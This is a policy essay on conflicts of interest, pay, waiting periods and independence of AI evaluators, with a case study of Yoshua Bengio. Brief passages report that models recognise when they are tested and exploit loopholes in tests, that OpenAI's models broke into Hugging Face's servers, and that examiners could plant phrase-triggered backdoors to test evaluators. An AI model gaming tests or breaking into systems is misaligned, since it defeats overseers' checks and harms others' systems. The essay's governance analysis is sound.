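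The numbers count the interviews in which someone singled out a channel. They don't measure how often companies use that channel or whether it works, and Wei and colleagues did not choose the interviewees at random. Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about the industry's influence. Wei and colleagues define capture as industry influence causing a result that harms the public interest, so a list of contacts can't prove it. At the time of the interviews, nobody was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI in the United States. One expert expected moves between government and industry jobs to become a serious problem once there were rules to enforce, because few credible leaders in AI policy both lacked industry ties and would not seek an industry job after leaving government.

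More recent work suggests the worry was reasonable. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) maps the industry's influence on regulation. Its findings, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, include former policymakers who took jobs with major AI companies and public officials who owned shares in companies under regulation. The people who appoint evaluators should answer the same questions as the candidates, because a minister who holds AI shares is poorly placed to judge whether an evaluator's shares are acceptable.

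### How ties affect honest people

A tie to a company can bias people who don't intend to favor it. In 2006, Don Moore and colleagues described how this happens to financial auditors and called it moral seduction. Auditors have to interpret many ambiguous figures. Those who want to keep a client tend to accept the interpretation that suits them, usually without noticing, and each small concession makes the next one seem normal.

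AI evaluations leave just as much room for interpretation. Suppose a model completes a simulated cyberattack in 3 of 20 attempts. The evaluator has to decide whether to give it more time or better tools, whether some failures came from a fault in the test, and whether to call 3 in 20 "limited" or "significant". Acting in good faith, an evaluator who would like the company to invite her back could decide that 20 attempts were enough, while one who had predicted disaster could keep testing until the model did better.

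Companies can also influence a field without changing anyone's mind. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a company need only support scientists whose topics and methods already tend to produce welcome results. A former congressional staffer similarly told Wei and colleagues that the industry can back "people who genuinely have ideological commitments" that match its own. Such a scientist can honestly say the money didn't affect her views, but it does affect which scientists can pay for more research. In the social media articles, company links were unusually common in work on how people share misinformation and rare in work on the dynamics of the platforms, though Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't show that funding caused the difference.

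Shared beliefs may have a similar effect on AI evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Its donors have paid for much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI. Bak-Coleman traces people who have moved between AI companies, these donors and the evaluators. The head of one evaluator, Guidelight, had previously advised OpenAI and run an AI programme at a philanthropic fund. Critics see a monoculture in which a small circle trains, funds and employs the people who are supposed to check one another.

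Critics disagree about how this monoculture might bias evaluators. Bak-Coleman calls predictions that AI will destroy humanity "crank claims". The LessWrong post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by someone who takes the danger of extinction seriously and belongs to the same community as the evaluators, argues that their work has ended up helping the companies. Evaluators could both exaggerate the danger and help the companies that create it. For example, their beliefs could determine which risks they test for, and their friendships could soften how they write up the results. But nobody has yet measured whether evaluators from this circle reach different findings from other evaluators given the same model and access, so the evidence for a monoculture in careers and funding is stronger than the evidence that it biases results.

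Kalkar and colleagues suggest that independent verification organisations should not decide which risks call for regulation. If a legislature chooses the risks, evaluators' beliefs have less influence on what they look for, though those beliefs still affect how thoroughly they look.

### Disclosure, recusal and exclusion

Disclosure is the mildest remedy. It takes almost no effort, excludes no experts, and lets readers treat a finding with caution. But it depends on people reporting their own ties, and more than half the linked social media articles were published without that disclosure. Readers must also guess how much to discount a result. Few people could say how much less to believe a safety test because the tester once consulted for the company.

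Recusal removes an expert from particular decisions but keeps them available for others. Its usefulness depends on how broadly the rule defines a conflict. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which write guidelines for heart doctors, count a tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with the one under discussion. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. If an AI overseer copied this rule, an expert with a grant from one frontier company could not vote on decisions about any of them, since they all compete. A narrower rule would let her judge the rivals of the company that pays her, which could benefit that company as much as letting her judge it directly. Recusal is also little help when a decision, such as a licensing rule, affects the whole industry.

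Excluding experts who have ties to AI companies removes the conflict of interest. David Michaels, who ran the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration for longer than anyone else, wrote that "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties to the European Commission, quotes him in support of strict selection for the panel that helps to enforce the EU's AI Act. The Act admits only experts who can show that they are independent of every AI provider, but it also refers to actively managing conflicts, which ICCL considers impossible when companies have invested so heavily in academia. ICCL also argues for strict selection because companies can challenge a decision in court if the experts behind it were not objectively impartial, and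 such a challenge succeeded in March 2024 in a case about medicines.

ICCL expected the Commission to find enough experts without ties to the companies easily, which is plausible for a panel that reads documents. If the Commission couldn't find enough, the experts with conflicts could sit on the Act's separate advisory forum instead. Michaels's rule has much greater drawbacks where the work requires former company staff, such as people who have trained frontier models. If an overseer excluded all of them permanently, its staff might be unable to tell when a company had left something out of its records, which would also benefit the companies.

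Excluding experts with company ties does less harm if the exclusion is temporary. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and for cooling-off periods when people move between companies and auditors in either direction. The length of the period before an expert can become an auditor is a compromise, since four years away from a company would weaken most ties but leave the expert's knowledge of training methods badly out of date. Making auditors wait before joining a company removes the hope of an immediate job during the audit without this drawback, though it may make auditor posts harder to fill.

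An appointer can use a test from the nonprofit evaluator METR to decide when disclosure is not enough. As Bak-Coleman quotes it, staff should write down every potential conflict and each person's part in the work, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it all would have "materially less trust in the assessment". If so, the person with the conflict needs a different role. It would be better for someone outside the organisation to apply the test, since those inside may be too used to their own ties to find them odd.

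### Three invented candidates

The first candidate is a professor who designs tests for AI systems. Company A pays her university $300,000 over three years, enough for two doctoral students, and has no say over what she publishes. If she joins a panel that reviews published research, disclosing the grant would probably be enough, provided someone else drafts any passage about Company A. If she is hired to test models, she should not assess Company A's models or compare them with its rivals' while the grant lasts. She could still assess the other five companies that have promised to hire auditors, one at a time, or none of them if the overseer adopts the cardiologists' rule. Excluding her altogether would be excessive unless her laboratory could not survive without the money. In that case, her students' careers depend on the grant, so she has more to lose than its size suggests.

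A second candidate left Company B a year ago, after helping to run its largest training runs, and still owns $2 million of its shares. The overseer would pay him $200,000 a year. If a damaging report reduced the value of Company B by 5%, he would lose $100,000, or half a year's salary. Disclosing the shares would inform the public of this incentive but wouldn't reduce it. Keeping him off work on Company B would help, but a damaging report about a rival might raise the value of his shares. The best course is to make him sell the shares before he starts and then keep him away from decisions about Company B for a fixed period. If he can't sell because Company B isn't publicly traded, it is safer to exclude him from any post with a vote. He could still teach the overseer's staff what a training record normally contains, while someone without shares decides what to examine and signs the findings.

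The last candidate is a nonprofit evaluator with 20 staff. It takes no money from AI companies but rents desks in a building where employees of Company C also work. One of its testers lives with a Company C engineer, and several other testers have friends at the company. METR has disclosed similar ties, namely strong friendships with company employees and a shared research centre. This disclosure is useful, but Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

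In this case, the tester should have no part in any work on Company C. The organisation can't recuse everyone who has a friend at the company without losing much of its team, and excluding the whole organisation would waste working test equipment and 20 trained people. Moving to another building would cost far less, and an appointer could make the move a condition of the job. The friendships would remain, so for the most important findings, a second evaluator whose staff come from another field, such as aviation safety or banking supervision, should repeat the test before seeing the first evaluator's results.

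## Attracting experts to outside oversight and keeping them there

The stricter an overseer is about conflicts of interest, the more an expert gives up by joining it. A researcher who leaves a frontier company may have to sell her shares, forfeit those that have not yet vested, and accept a delay before she can go back. Good pay makes up for some of this. Access to models, legal protection and decent career prospects also help, though they attract different people, and some can make an overseer less independent.

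### Pay

Anthropic's filing to go public shows the pay that overseers are competing with. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts the cost at $107,000 per worker a month. *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the filing, reports that the company had 5,300 employees in the third quarter of 2026 and that equity made up $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion in employee costs. At that rate, each employee accounts for about $830,000 a year in equity and $450,000 in salary, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. These averages include salespeople and office staff, so researchers probably receive more.

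The shares have turned out to be worth far more than those accounts suggest. At the offering price of $83, Anthropic employees' options and restricted stock are worth $232.5 billion, or about $43.9 million per worker, before tax and the purchase price of the options, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). Early hires hold much more than recent ones. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, reports that at least 400 early hires will be worth $100 million or more. Quartz reports that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, which is about six times what Google paid before it went public, according to Fortune (2026).

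Nonprofit evaluators can't offer shares, but some pay high salaries. METR's *Careers* page describes base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", and in March 2026 METR advertised a research post at $250,000 to $450,000, and possibly much more for exceptional people. An older, undated METR advert listed $158,000 to $365,000.

Governments pay much less. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers technical staff £65,000 to £145,000, according to an advert on GrabJobs. Even these salaries require an exception to normal civil service pay. At the highest level, the base salary is £68,770 and a "technical talent allowance" adds £76,230. AISI also contributes 28.97% of the base salary alone to a pension, according to its *Careers* page, or about £19,900 at that level.

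Academic pay is lower still at the start of a career. The Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has advertised research associate posts at about £45,500 to £51,500. Its junior salaries are similar to those at British universities. A permanent senior post there paid £96,000 to £115,000.

| Employer and post | Pay per year | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
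| Anthropic, average employee | About $1.29 million | All staff costs, including $830,000 in equity |
| METR, researcher | $250,000 to $450,000 | Base salary |
| AISI, technical staff | £65,000 to £145,000 | Base salary and allowance |
| Alan Turing Institute, senior researcher | £96,000 to £115,000 | Salary |
| Alan Turing Institute, research associate | £45,505 to £51,465 | Salary, fixed-term post |

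A well-funded nonprofit can come close to matching a frontier company's cash pay, but no salary can match the equity. AISI can't match even the cash, since £145,000 is about $190,000 at an assumed rate of $1.30 to the pound. It can still pay more than universities. A research associate who moved from the Turing Institute to a mid-level post at AISI could double her salary. Public money is therefore most effective at recruiting early-career academics and least effective at recruiting engineers who are halfway through earning their shares.

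Anthropic's IPO may have created another group of candidates, people who have made so much money that salary hardly matters. They know how a frontier company works, but they would have to sell their shares before taking a government job. US federal employees who must sell an investment to avoid a conflict of interest can get a certificate that defers the capital gains tax, which a nonprofit evaluator can't offer its staff, provided that they put the proceeds into government bonds or diversified funds.

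An overseer funded by donations will need ever larger donors if it raises salaries whenever the AI companies do. There may be few such donors without investments in AI.

### Access and computing power

Some researchers join companies mainly because they want to work on the best models with plenty of computing power. AISI tries to attract the same people by offering them access to several frontier models before release, "ample compute", and freedom from the pressure to make products. No university can buy access to an unreleased model. But AISI's access depends on agreements with the companies. If one of them withdrew, AISI would lose some of its appeal to researchers as well as evidence about that company's models.

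Public computing programmes let researchers train small models or study models that anyone can download. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, which gives researchers time on government and commercial computers. Britain's counterpart includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. These programmes don't own the leading closed models, so the American pilot turned to the companies for access. OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in credits for research on topics that included AI safety and evaluation, which meant a public programme was relying on a company to pay for studies of its own products.

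Companies also give credits directly to researchers. OpenAI's programme has offered up to $1,000 each, which is enough for a student's first experiments but not for a serious evaluation. Assuming one attempt at a long task costs $20, the full $1,000 pays for 50 attempts, too few to distinguish reliably between a model that fails 5% of the time and one that fails 10%.

Researchers who get larger credits from an AI company have more to lose if it withdraws them. A professor whose doctoral student is halfway through a thesis on one company's models has a reason not to annoy that company, even if nobody there has complained about her work. Benesch, Geurkink and colleagues (2022) told the US government that companies had revoked the access of researchers who studied them with their own tools and accounts. They asked the government to favour researchers independent of the industry and to find funding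 partners outside it. They also criticised a joint programme in which Amazon helped to pay for research on fairness in AI.

Cash from a funder other than the AI company is better than credits from the company, because a researcher can spend it with any provider. If she can only get credits, the company should give her all the credits for the project in advance and give up any right to cancel them.

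### Legal protection for good-faith testing

Outsiders often test models without a contract. A researcher might open an ordinary account and try to get the model to write malware. If she succeeds, she has probably broken the terms of service, and the company could close her account or sue her. A "safe harbour" is a company's promise to do neither if she tests in good faith and follows certain rules.

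Stanford HAI made the case for a safe harbour for outside AI researchers in a policy brief in February 2025. The brief drew on a review of seven major AI developers' policies, the access they gave and how they enforced their rules. None of the seven offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. Some paid for reports of security flaws, but few encouraged research on safety. Many prominent companies had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour.

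Someone who wants help with a weapon could claim to be doing research, so Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions. Testers would have to follow published rules, report flaws responsibly, and not take or misuse sensitive information. They would not get blanket immunity, and in a dispute they would have to show that they had met the conditions. A company could adopt this arrangement without waiting for a law, by changing its terms and promising not to retaliate.

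Other software already has this kind of protection. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced it would no longer seek criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, as CyberScoop recounts. The policy doesn't clearly cover someone who tests whether a chatbot gives racist hiring advice, because racist advice isn't a security flaw. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said laws need to cover bias, discrimination and harmful outputs explicitly. He added that real examples of research people had abandoned out of fear would help make the case, which suggests that advocates had few.

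Progress since then has been modest. In January 2026 the security company HackerOne (2026) launched a standard statement for AI research that any company can adopt, but its announcement named no AI company that had done so. The firm's 2022 statement for ordinary software gives an idea of how far a voluntary promise can spread. HackerOne calls it widely adopted. The *HackerOne Program Audit* (pwnkit, 2026), an unsigned count based on unpublished data, found it in 171 of 590 programmes (29%).

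American legislators have concentrated on protecting official evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues compare eight US laws and bills and note immunity for evaluators in only one, a federal draft from June 2026. The draft would shield licensed verification organisations from lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct, but would not protect a student with an ordinary account.

A safe harbour costs an overseer nothing and mainly attracts academics and independent researchers. It would hardly matter to an evaluator who works under contract, and it gives no access to internal records. It also binds only the company that offers it, and that company could still interpret "good faith" narrowly when a finding is embarrassing. An outside arbitrator would help prevent such narrow interpretations.

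### Training, publication and a recognised qualification

A career in evaluation is hard to plan because it has no standard entry route and no qualification that other employers recognise. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an accredited certifying body issue a "Certified Evaluation Professional" credential, modelled on an existing certificate in AI governance. An organisation could be approved to check AI systems only if its staff held current certificates.

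They also want evaluators to take proficiency tests, some of them hidden among routine assignments so that evaluators can't tell which cases are real. In AI, an examiner might plant a flaw in a model, such as harmful behaviour that starts only after a certain phrase, and see which evaluators find it. This would show more about their skill than an exam on evaluation methods, and it would let an aviation engineer or a fraud investigator prove her ability without a doctorate in computer science.

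Certification could do harm if it is introduced too early. Kalkar and colleagues themselves worry that evaluation will shrink to checklists, and a certificate that rewards people for knowing the checklist would speed that up. Even a certificate that requires renewal every two years, like one for privacy specialists, could become outdated, because frontier companies may release several generations of models in that time. The first certificates should probably test lasting skills, such as experimental design and statistics, and leave current methods to short courses.

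Academics also need to publish, or they will struggle to return to a university. Confidential work for a company leaves a gap in their record. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending full reports to the company and the body that oversees evaluators, and to the relevant regulator or court if the company has to correct something. They would publish a short statement on each evaluation, and pool anonymous findings for policymakers and the bodies that set standards and test methods. An overseer could also give experts the right to publish new methods, which usually reveal less about a company than results do. AISI offers opportunities to publish, annual stipends for learning, and five days a year for training.

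Vetting can undo some of this. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts, but some posts are not open to all of them. One post listed on IT Jobs Watch, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, required security clearance, for which a candidate needs at least two years of UK residence, and a willingness to undergo a higher level of vetting that usually requires ten. A Canadian who had just left a laboratory in San Francisco could not take that post straight away.

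The length of a contract affects independence as well as recruitment. The Turing Institute advertised one research post for two years. If an overseer hired someone for that long, she would be looking for her next job by the second year, quite possibly at a company she was inspecting. A five-year contract is safer. An overseer can also take professors on secondment, since they have secure posts to return to. Someone seconded from a frontier company would return to that company, so she should teach and advise rather than make oversight decisions.

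### Waiting periods

Regulators can lose experts to the industry they oversee, as has happened in drug regulation. In 2016 Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad published a study of 55 doctors who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the US Food and Drug Administration between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 went on to work or consult for the drug industry. The study doesn't show that any of them had been lenient. Later that year Congress let the agency pay some scientists up to $400,000, the President's salary, to help it compete for staff.

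David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi studied the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left for the private sector when enforcement was strict. That fits the idea that banks hire regulators because they understand demanding rules, rather than to reward them for going easy on the industry. More regulators also left during booms, which is a bad sign for AI overseers trying to keep staff during the current AI boom.

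Banking law takes a moderate approach. Under a US law of 2004, senior examiners can't work for a bank they examined until one year after they leave the regulator, but they can join a different bank at once. There are only a handful of frontier AI companies, so an AI overseer could extend the ban to all of them, though this would make its jobs much less attractive.

Suppose an evaluator serves for three years and has an even chance of wanting to join a frontier company afterwards. The company would pay her $1.29 million a year, Anthropic's average staff cost, and she could earn $350,000 a year elsewhere while she waited to join. Each year of waiting would cost her $940,000 if she wanted to join, or $470,000 on average given the even chance.

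| Waiting period | Expected loss | Loss per year of service |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $235,000 | $78,000 |
| 12 months | $470,000 | $157,000 |
| 24 months | $940,000 | $313,000 |

A two-year wait before joining an AI company has almost the same effect on this evaluator as taking away her salary. Someone who is sure she will never join a company loses nothing, so a long wait selects for people committed to oversight. That is partly its purpose, but it also puts off talented 28-year-olds who don't know what they will want at 31. Six months to a year seems a reasonable compromise, with a ban on job talks during an assessment. If the overseer pays her during the wait, it loses far fewer applicants.

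Some overseers can't, on their own, make departing staff wait before joining an AI company. California voids most contracts that stop employees from taking another job, so METR, an evaluator based in Berkeley, would probably need a law requiring the wait.

### A package for one researcher

A researcher ten years into her career might have a five-year contract with an independent American overseer. She owns no shares in AI companies and agrees to wait six months before joining one. Her employer's yearly costs might look like this.

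| Item | Cost per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $350,000 | Middle of METR's March 2026 range |
| Retirement contribution | $28,000 | 8% of salary, the most METR will match |
| Health insurance and payroll taxes | $42,000 | Assumption |
| Computing | $105,000 | Assumption: eight rented chips at $3 an hour each, running half the time |
| Access to commercial models | $50,000 | Assumption: bought at list price, with no company credits |
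| Training, certification and conferences | $10,000 | Assumption |
| Legal advice and insurance | $15,000 | Assumption |
| Paid waiting period | $35,000 | Six months' salary, spread over five years |
| **Total** | **$635,000** | |

More than a quarter of the total budget for an expert pays for computing, model access and legal cover, which make her more independent but don't add to her income. An overseer could save money by accepting computing credits from the AI companies, but it would come to regret this because its expert would then depend on the companies she oversees.

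The earlier estimate was that six companies would need 192 evaluation staff. Giving all of them the same package would cost about $122 million a year, which Anthropic spent on its own staff in about a week during the third quarter. An Anthropic researcher who joined the overseer would keep roughly the same cash pay but give up about $830,000 a year in shares, and the overseer would have to find people willing to do that.

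## Appointing academic scientists: the case of Yoshua Bengio

Governments think of university professors first when they want an impartial judge of AI, partly because most professors have no unvested shares to give up. Better reasons are that a university can't easily dismiss a tenured professor whose findings annoy a company or a minister, and that professors publish their work, so other scientists can find mistakes in it. Professors also usually have no product whose sales depend on the result.

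An appointer can't assume that academic AI scientists are independent of the industry. The Abdallas found that most computer science faculty had at some point worked for a big technology company or taken money from one, and some professors start companies or laboratories of their own. Yoshua Bengio is a useful case because he is about as strong a candidate as universities can offer, and he also runs an organisation that builds AI.

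### His career and roles

Bengio is the most cited scientist alive, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. People often call him, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun the three "godfathers" of AI for their work on the neural networks behind today's models. He has taught at the Université de Montréal since 1993 and founded Mila, a nonprofit AI institute in Montreal. He once had a commercial interest in AI through Element AI, a company he co-founded in 2016 that sold AI to businesses and was later bought by the software company ServiceNow. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI.

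Bengio's main oversight role is chairing the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science, and he also co-chairs the UN AI panel. Neither post lets him inspect a company or stop it from releasing a model.

### The International AI Safety Report

World leaders asked for the report at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Britain, the host, commissioned Bengio to produce it. The UK government (2025) agreed with the other participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until the report has a long-term international home. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

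More than 30 people wrote the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Specialists commented on early drafts. The writers then sent a combined draft to an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to 24 senior advisers who were researchers or policy experts, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers considered all the comments and decided which to accept.

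Governments choose their own nominees to the panel, and some choose officials. A July 2025 list of panel members in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* includes both Canada's chief science adviser and a professor from São Paulo. The nominees give only technical feedback, and no government can delete a sentence from the report. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

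Bengio has more power over the text than anyone else. The rules for the first edition, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), gave him the final decision on its scope, writers and wording. Panel members who still disagreed with a near-final draft could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The second edition describes the writers as sharing control of the content under his leadership, though he still has ultimate responsibility.

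Companies can comment but have no veto. The 18 industry reviewers of the second edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Company review is a sensible way to catch factual errors, since the companies know things outsiders don't, but it also gives them a chance to soften a passage. Anyone who copies this arrangement should publish the companies' comments with the writers' replies, as the climate panel does, so that readers can see what changed.

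The secretariat is less independent than the writers. It consists of nine people from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, and five from Mila. One of the five was also LawZero's press contact in August 2025. The secretariat has no vote on the findings, but under the 2024 rules it compiles the panel's comments and advises the chair on whom to recruit.

In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues find that testing a model reliably before release has become harder, because models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed. This makes internal logs more valuable to an overseer, since a clean result from questioning a model is less reassuring. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing serious risks, but most such measures are still voluntary.

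The report makes no policy recommendations, and it can become outdated within months. An interim update came out in October 2025 because a single annual report couldn't keep up with the field. Five months after the second edition came out, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, and no review of published research could have shown how they did it.

### LawZero and its money

LawZero's main project is "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. One use is as a guardrail for AI agents, where it would estimate how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and block the action if the risk was too high.

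LawZero's funding came first from philanthropists. Waters (2025), in *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*, reported that it had nearly $30 million and a staff of 15 researchers. The donors included Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. A Gates Foundation grant in August 2025 brought the total to more than $35 million, according to LawZero (2025).

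Governments have since become by far the largest funders. In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to LawZero, which Bengio puts at more than US$200 million. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that LawZero will open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing in Canada with two data centre companies. Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*, reported in February that it also wants to grow to more than 200 staff.

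These sums are large for a nonprofit but small for an AI company. If each of 200 staff cost $635,000 a year, like the American researcher in the earlier example, US$200 million would last about 19 months. The money might last longer in Montreal, where salaries are lower, but the estimate includes very little computing. Google spent nearly US$200 million on computing for a single model in 2023.

### Whether building AI gives him a stake

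Bengio has no shareholders to please, and LawZero says it was set up as a nonprofit so that neither markets nor governments could put pressure on it. This is a real difference from OpenAI, but LawZero still needs money, staff and a reason to exist.

If Bengio led an overseer that tested the monitoring systems AI companies already use and found that they caught almost every dangerous action, governments might wonder why they were paying for Scientist AI. In an open letter in October, Bengio (2026) wrote that LawZero had a plan to secure "billions more". Having that much money still to raise gives him a reason to doubt a reassuring result, even if he never notices the effect on his judgment.

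He is also competing with the AI companies for staff. In the same letter, he urged employees who truly prioritise safety to leave frontier AI companies, and wrote that LawZero and others like it lack time "and people like you". If he inspected those companies, he would be interviewing staff he was also trying to recruit. An engineer who hoped for a job at LawZero might tell him what he wanted to hear, and the company would have an excuse to keep its staff away from him.

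The conflict extends to policy. Bengio asked the UN Security Council in September for international agreements to promote technical solutions that make AI safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). LawZero's purpose is to build such solutions. He may well be right that the world needs them, and he presumably founded LawZero because he thought so, but someone else should judge whether a law ought to require them.

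Building AI does make Bengio a better-informed overseer. His researchers will train models, see them fail and learn which safety methods work, while a professor with only a few chips has to learn this by reading. He could probably use this knowledge best by teaching an oversight body's staff. If the body adopted the heart doctors' rule on competing products, he could discuss frontier models but not vote on them.

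### His funders' views

LawZero's first donors have strong opinions about AI. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and Open Philanthropy has spent heavily on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Critics who see a monoculture among AI evaluators would be familiar with both organisations. Jaan Tallinn, another donor, shares their concerns about AI and also led a large early investment in Anthropic.

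Government money dilutes the donors' influence but brings in new interests. In the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), the two countries say they aim to build their own AI capacity and rely less on foreign technology, and they name LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation. Both governments would therefore like LawZero to succeed, partly for economic reasons. An American company that received a bad report from Bengio would certainly cite this as a reason to doubt his impartiality.

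No public evidence suggests that any funder has tried to influence what Bengio writes. As with other grants, the risk of influence comes when the funding is up for renewal. An oversight body could reduce this risk by paying him directly and asking him to hand LawZero's fundraising to someone else during his appointment. That would be a lot to ask of LawZero's founder, and he might reasonably refuse.

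### Whether a known opinion disqualifies him

Bengio is open about his views. In BNN Bloomberg's *'We're losing control,' Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026), he calls for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls. At the Security Council, he also called for frontier AI to be licensed, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). In his October letter, he wrote that no risk of catastrophe is acceptable and that none of the companies is prepared to build AI safely.

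The obvious objection to appointing Bengio is that he has already made up his mind about the danger of AI. Someone who expects disaster will tend to read an ambiguous test result as a sign of it. He has also staked his reputation on the danger, because if AI turned out to be easy to control, he would have spent his last years in science warning about the wrong thing.

In his defence, almost everyone who understands frontier AI has an opinion about it. A rule against appointing people with opinions would leave only those who know little about the subject and those who keep their opinions to themselves. Readers can allow for Bengio's views because he has published them, and they can check a review of published research against the papers it cites.

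Bengio gave his own answer in July, when he presented the UN AI panel's first report. A reporter asked whether the panel's refusal to recommend policies was a weakness. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, Bengio replied that truth and preferences differ, and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". On this view, scientists may campaign elsewhere, as he does, but the panel should only set out the evidence. He drew a similar line in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview about the second safety report, where he gave some answers as the report's chair and others as a researcher.

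The distinction is sound, but it is hard to keep up in front of an audience. At the UN event Bengio also said it was his role to warn that AI might soon speed up its own development and that "we're not ready", which is close to a call for action. Xinhua introduced him as co-chair of the UN AI panel when it reported his request for agreements on safe-by-design AI, so few readers would have guessed that he was speaking for himself.

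A preference can also affect what a review studies, before anyone looks at the evidence. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that this happened on the UN AI panel. The panel defines AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning the people who design them or set their objectives. Salvaggio attributes this partly to Bengio's concern with AI that acts in ways its designers did not expect. The evidence for his influence is weak, since 40 experts agreed on the definition. Salvaggio's own comparison also shows that the OECD dropped the words "human-defined" from its definition in 2023, before the panel existed.

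The safety report is a better example. Its second edition covers only risks at the frontier of AI's abilities, and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition included. Bengio and colleagues explain that they narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, and that the UN AI panel would deal with the broader concerns. This division of labour is reasonable, and Bengio didn't make the decision alone, but it moved the report towards the risks he talks about most. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, had already criticised the original design for its narrow scope and limited set of stakeholders.

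There is also evidence that Bengio is impartial. Although he is alarmed about AI, the second edition includes several findings that aren't alarming. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress will slow or stop by 2030, point out simple tasks at which leading systems fail, and admit that there is limited data on how common some harms are. At the UN event, Bengio said he was agnostic about when AI might start to improve itself rapidly.

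He has also changed his mind when doing so was personally difficult. In the October letter, he admits that for years he played down the dangers because he wanted to continue the work he loved, and that after ChatGPT he could no longer play them down. This shows he can give up a comfortable belief, but also that, by his own account, he is capable of motivated reasoning. He now has new work that he loves, which could bias him in the same way.

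Bengio's opinions are acceptable in the chair of a scientific review with many authors and published sources, but they would be a serious problem in a licensing authority. If he refused a company a licence, its lawyers could show a court the letter in which he urged its staff to leave, and they could win the appeal even if he had decided the case fairly.

### Three other scientists

Choosing a different professor would change the ties and the opinions, though not always both.

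Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, holds views similar to Bengio's. He left Google in 2023, after a decade there, to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He has no laboratory to raise money for, but whoever appointed him would need to ask whether he still owns Google shares.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is much more sceptical about catastrophe. In a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, he and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and that people can control it mainly by deciding how to use it. They worry that measures such as licensing would concentrate power in a few companies.

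LeCun disagrees with Bengio most sharply. He has dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence, and he doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence. He is a professor at New York University and worked for Meta until the end of 2025, when he left to found AMI Labs, which is trying a different approach. LeCun therefore has a stake in the debate, as Bengio does, because the case for investing in AMI Labs is stronger if language models are a dead end, and the case for funding LawZero is stronger if they are dangerous.

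The last column of this table is a guess based on what each has said in public.

| Scientist | Ties to ask about | What he would probably test first in a new AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | LawZero and its funders | Whether it disobeys instructions or hides what it is doing |
| Hinton | Former job at Google | Much the same |
| Narayanan | Research grants | Whether it works reliably for the people who use it, and who bears the cost when it fails |
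| LeCun | AMI Labs, former job at Meta | Whether its abilities hold up on unfamiliar tasks |

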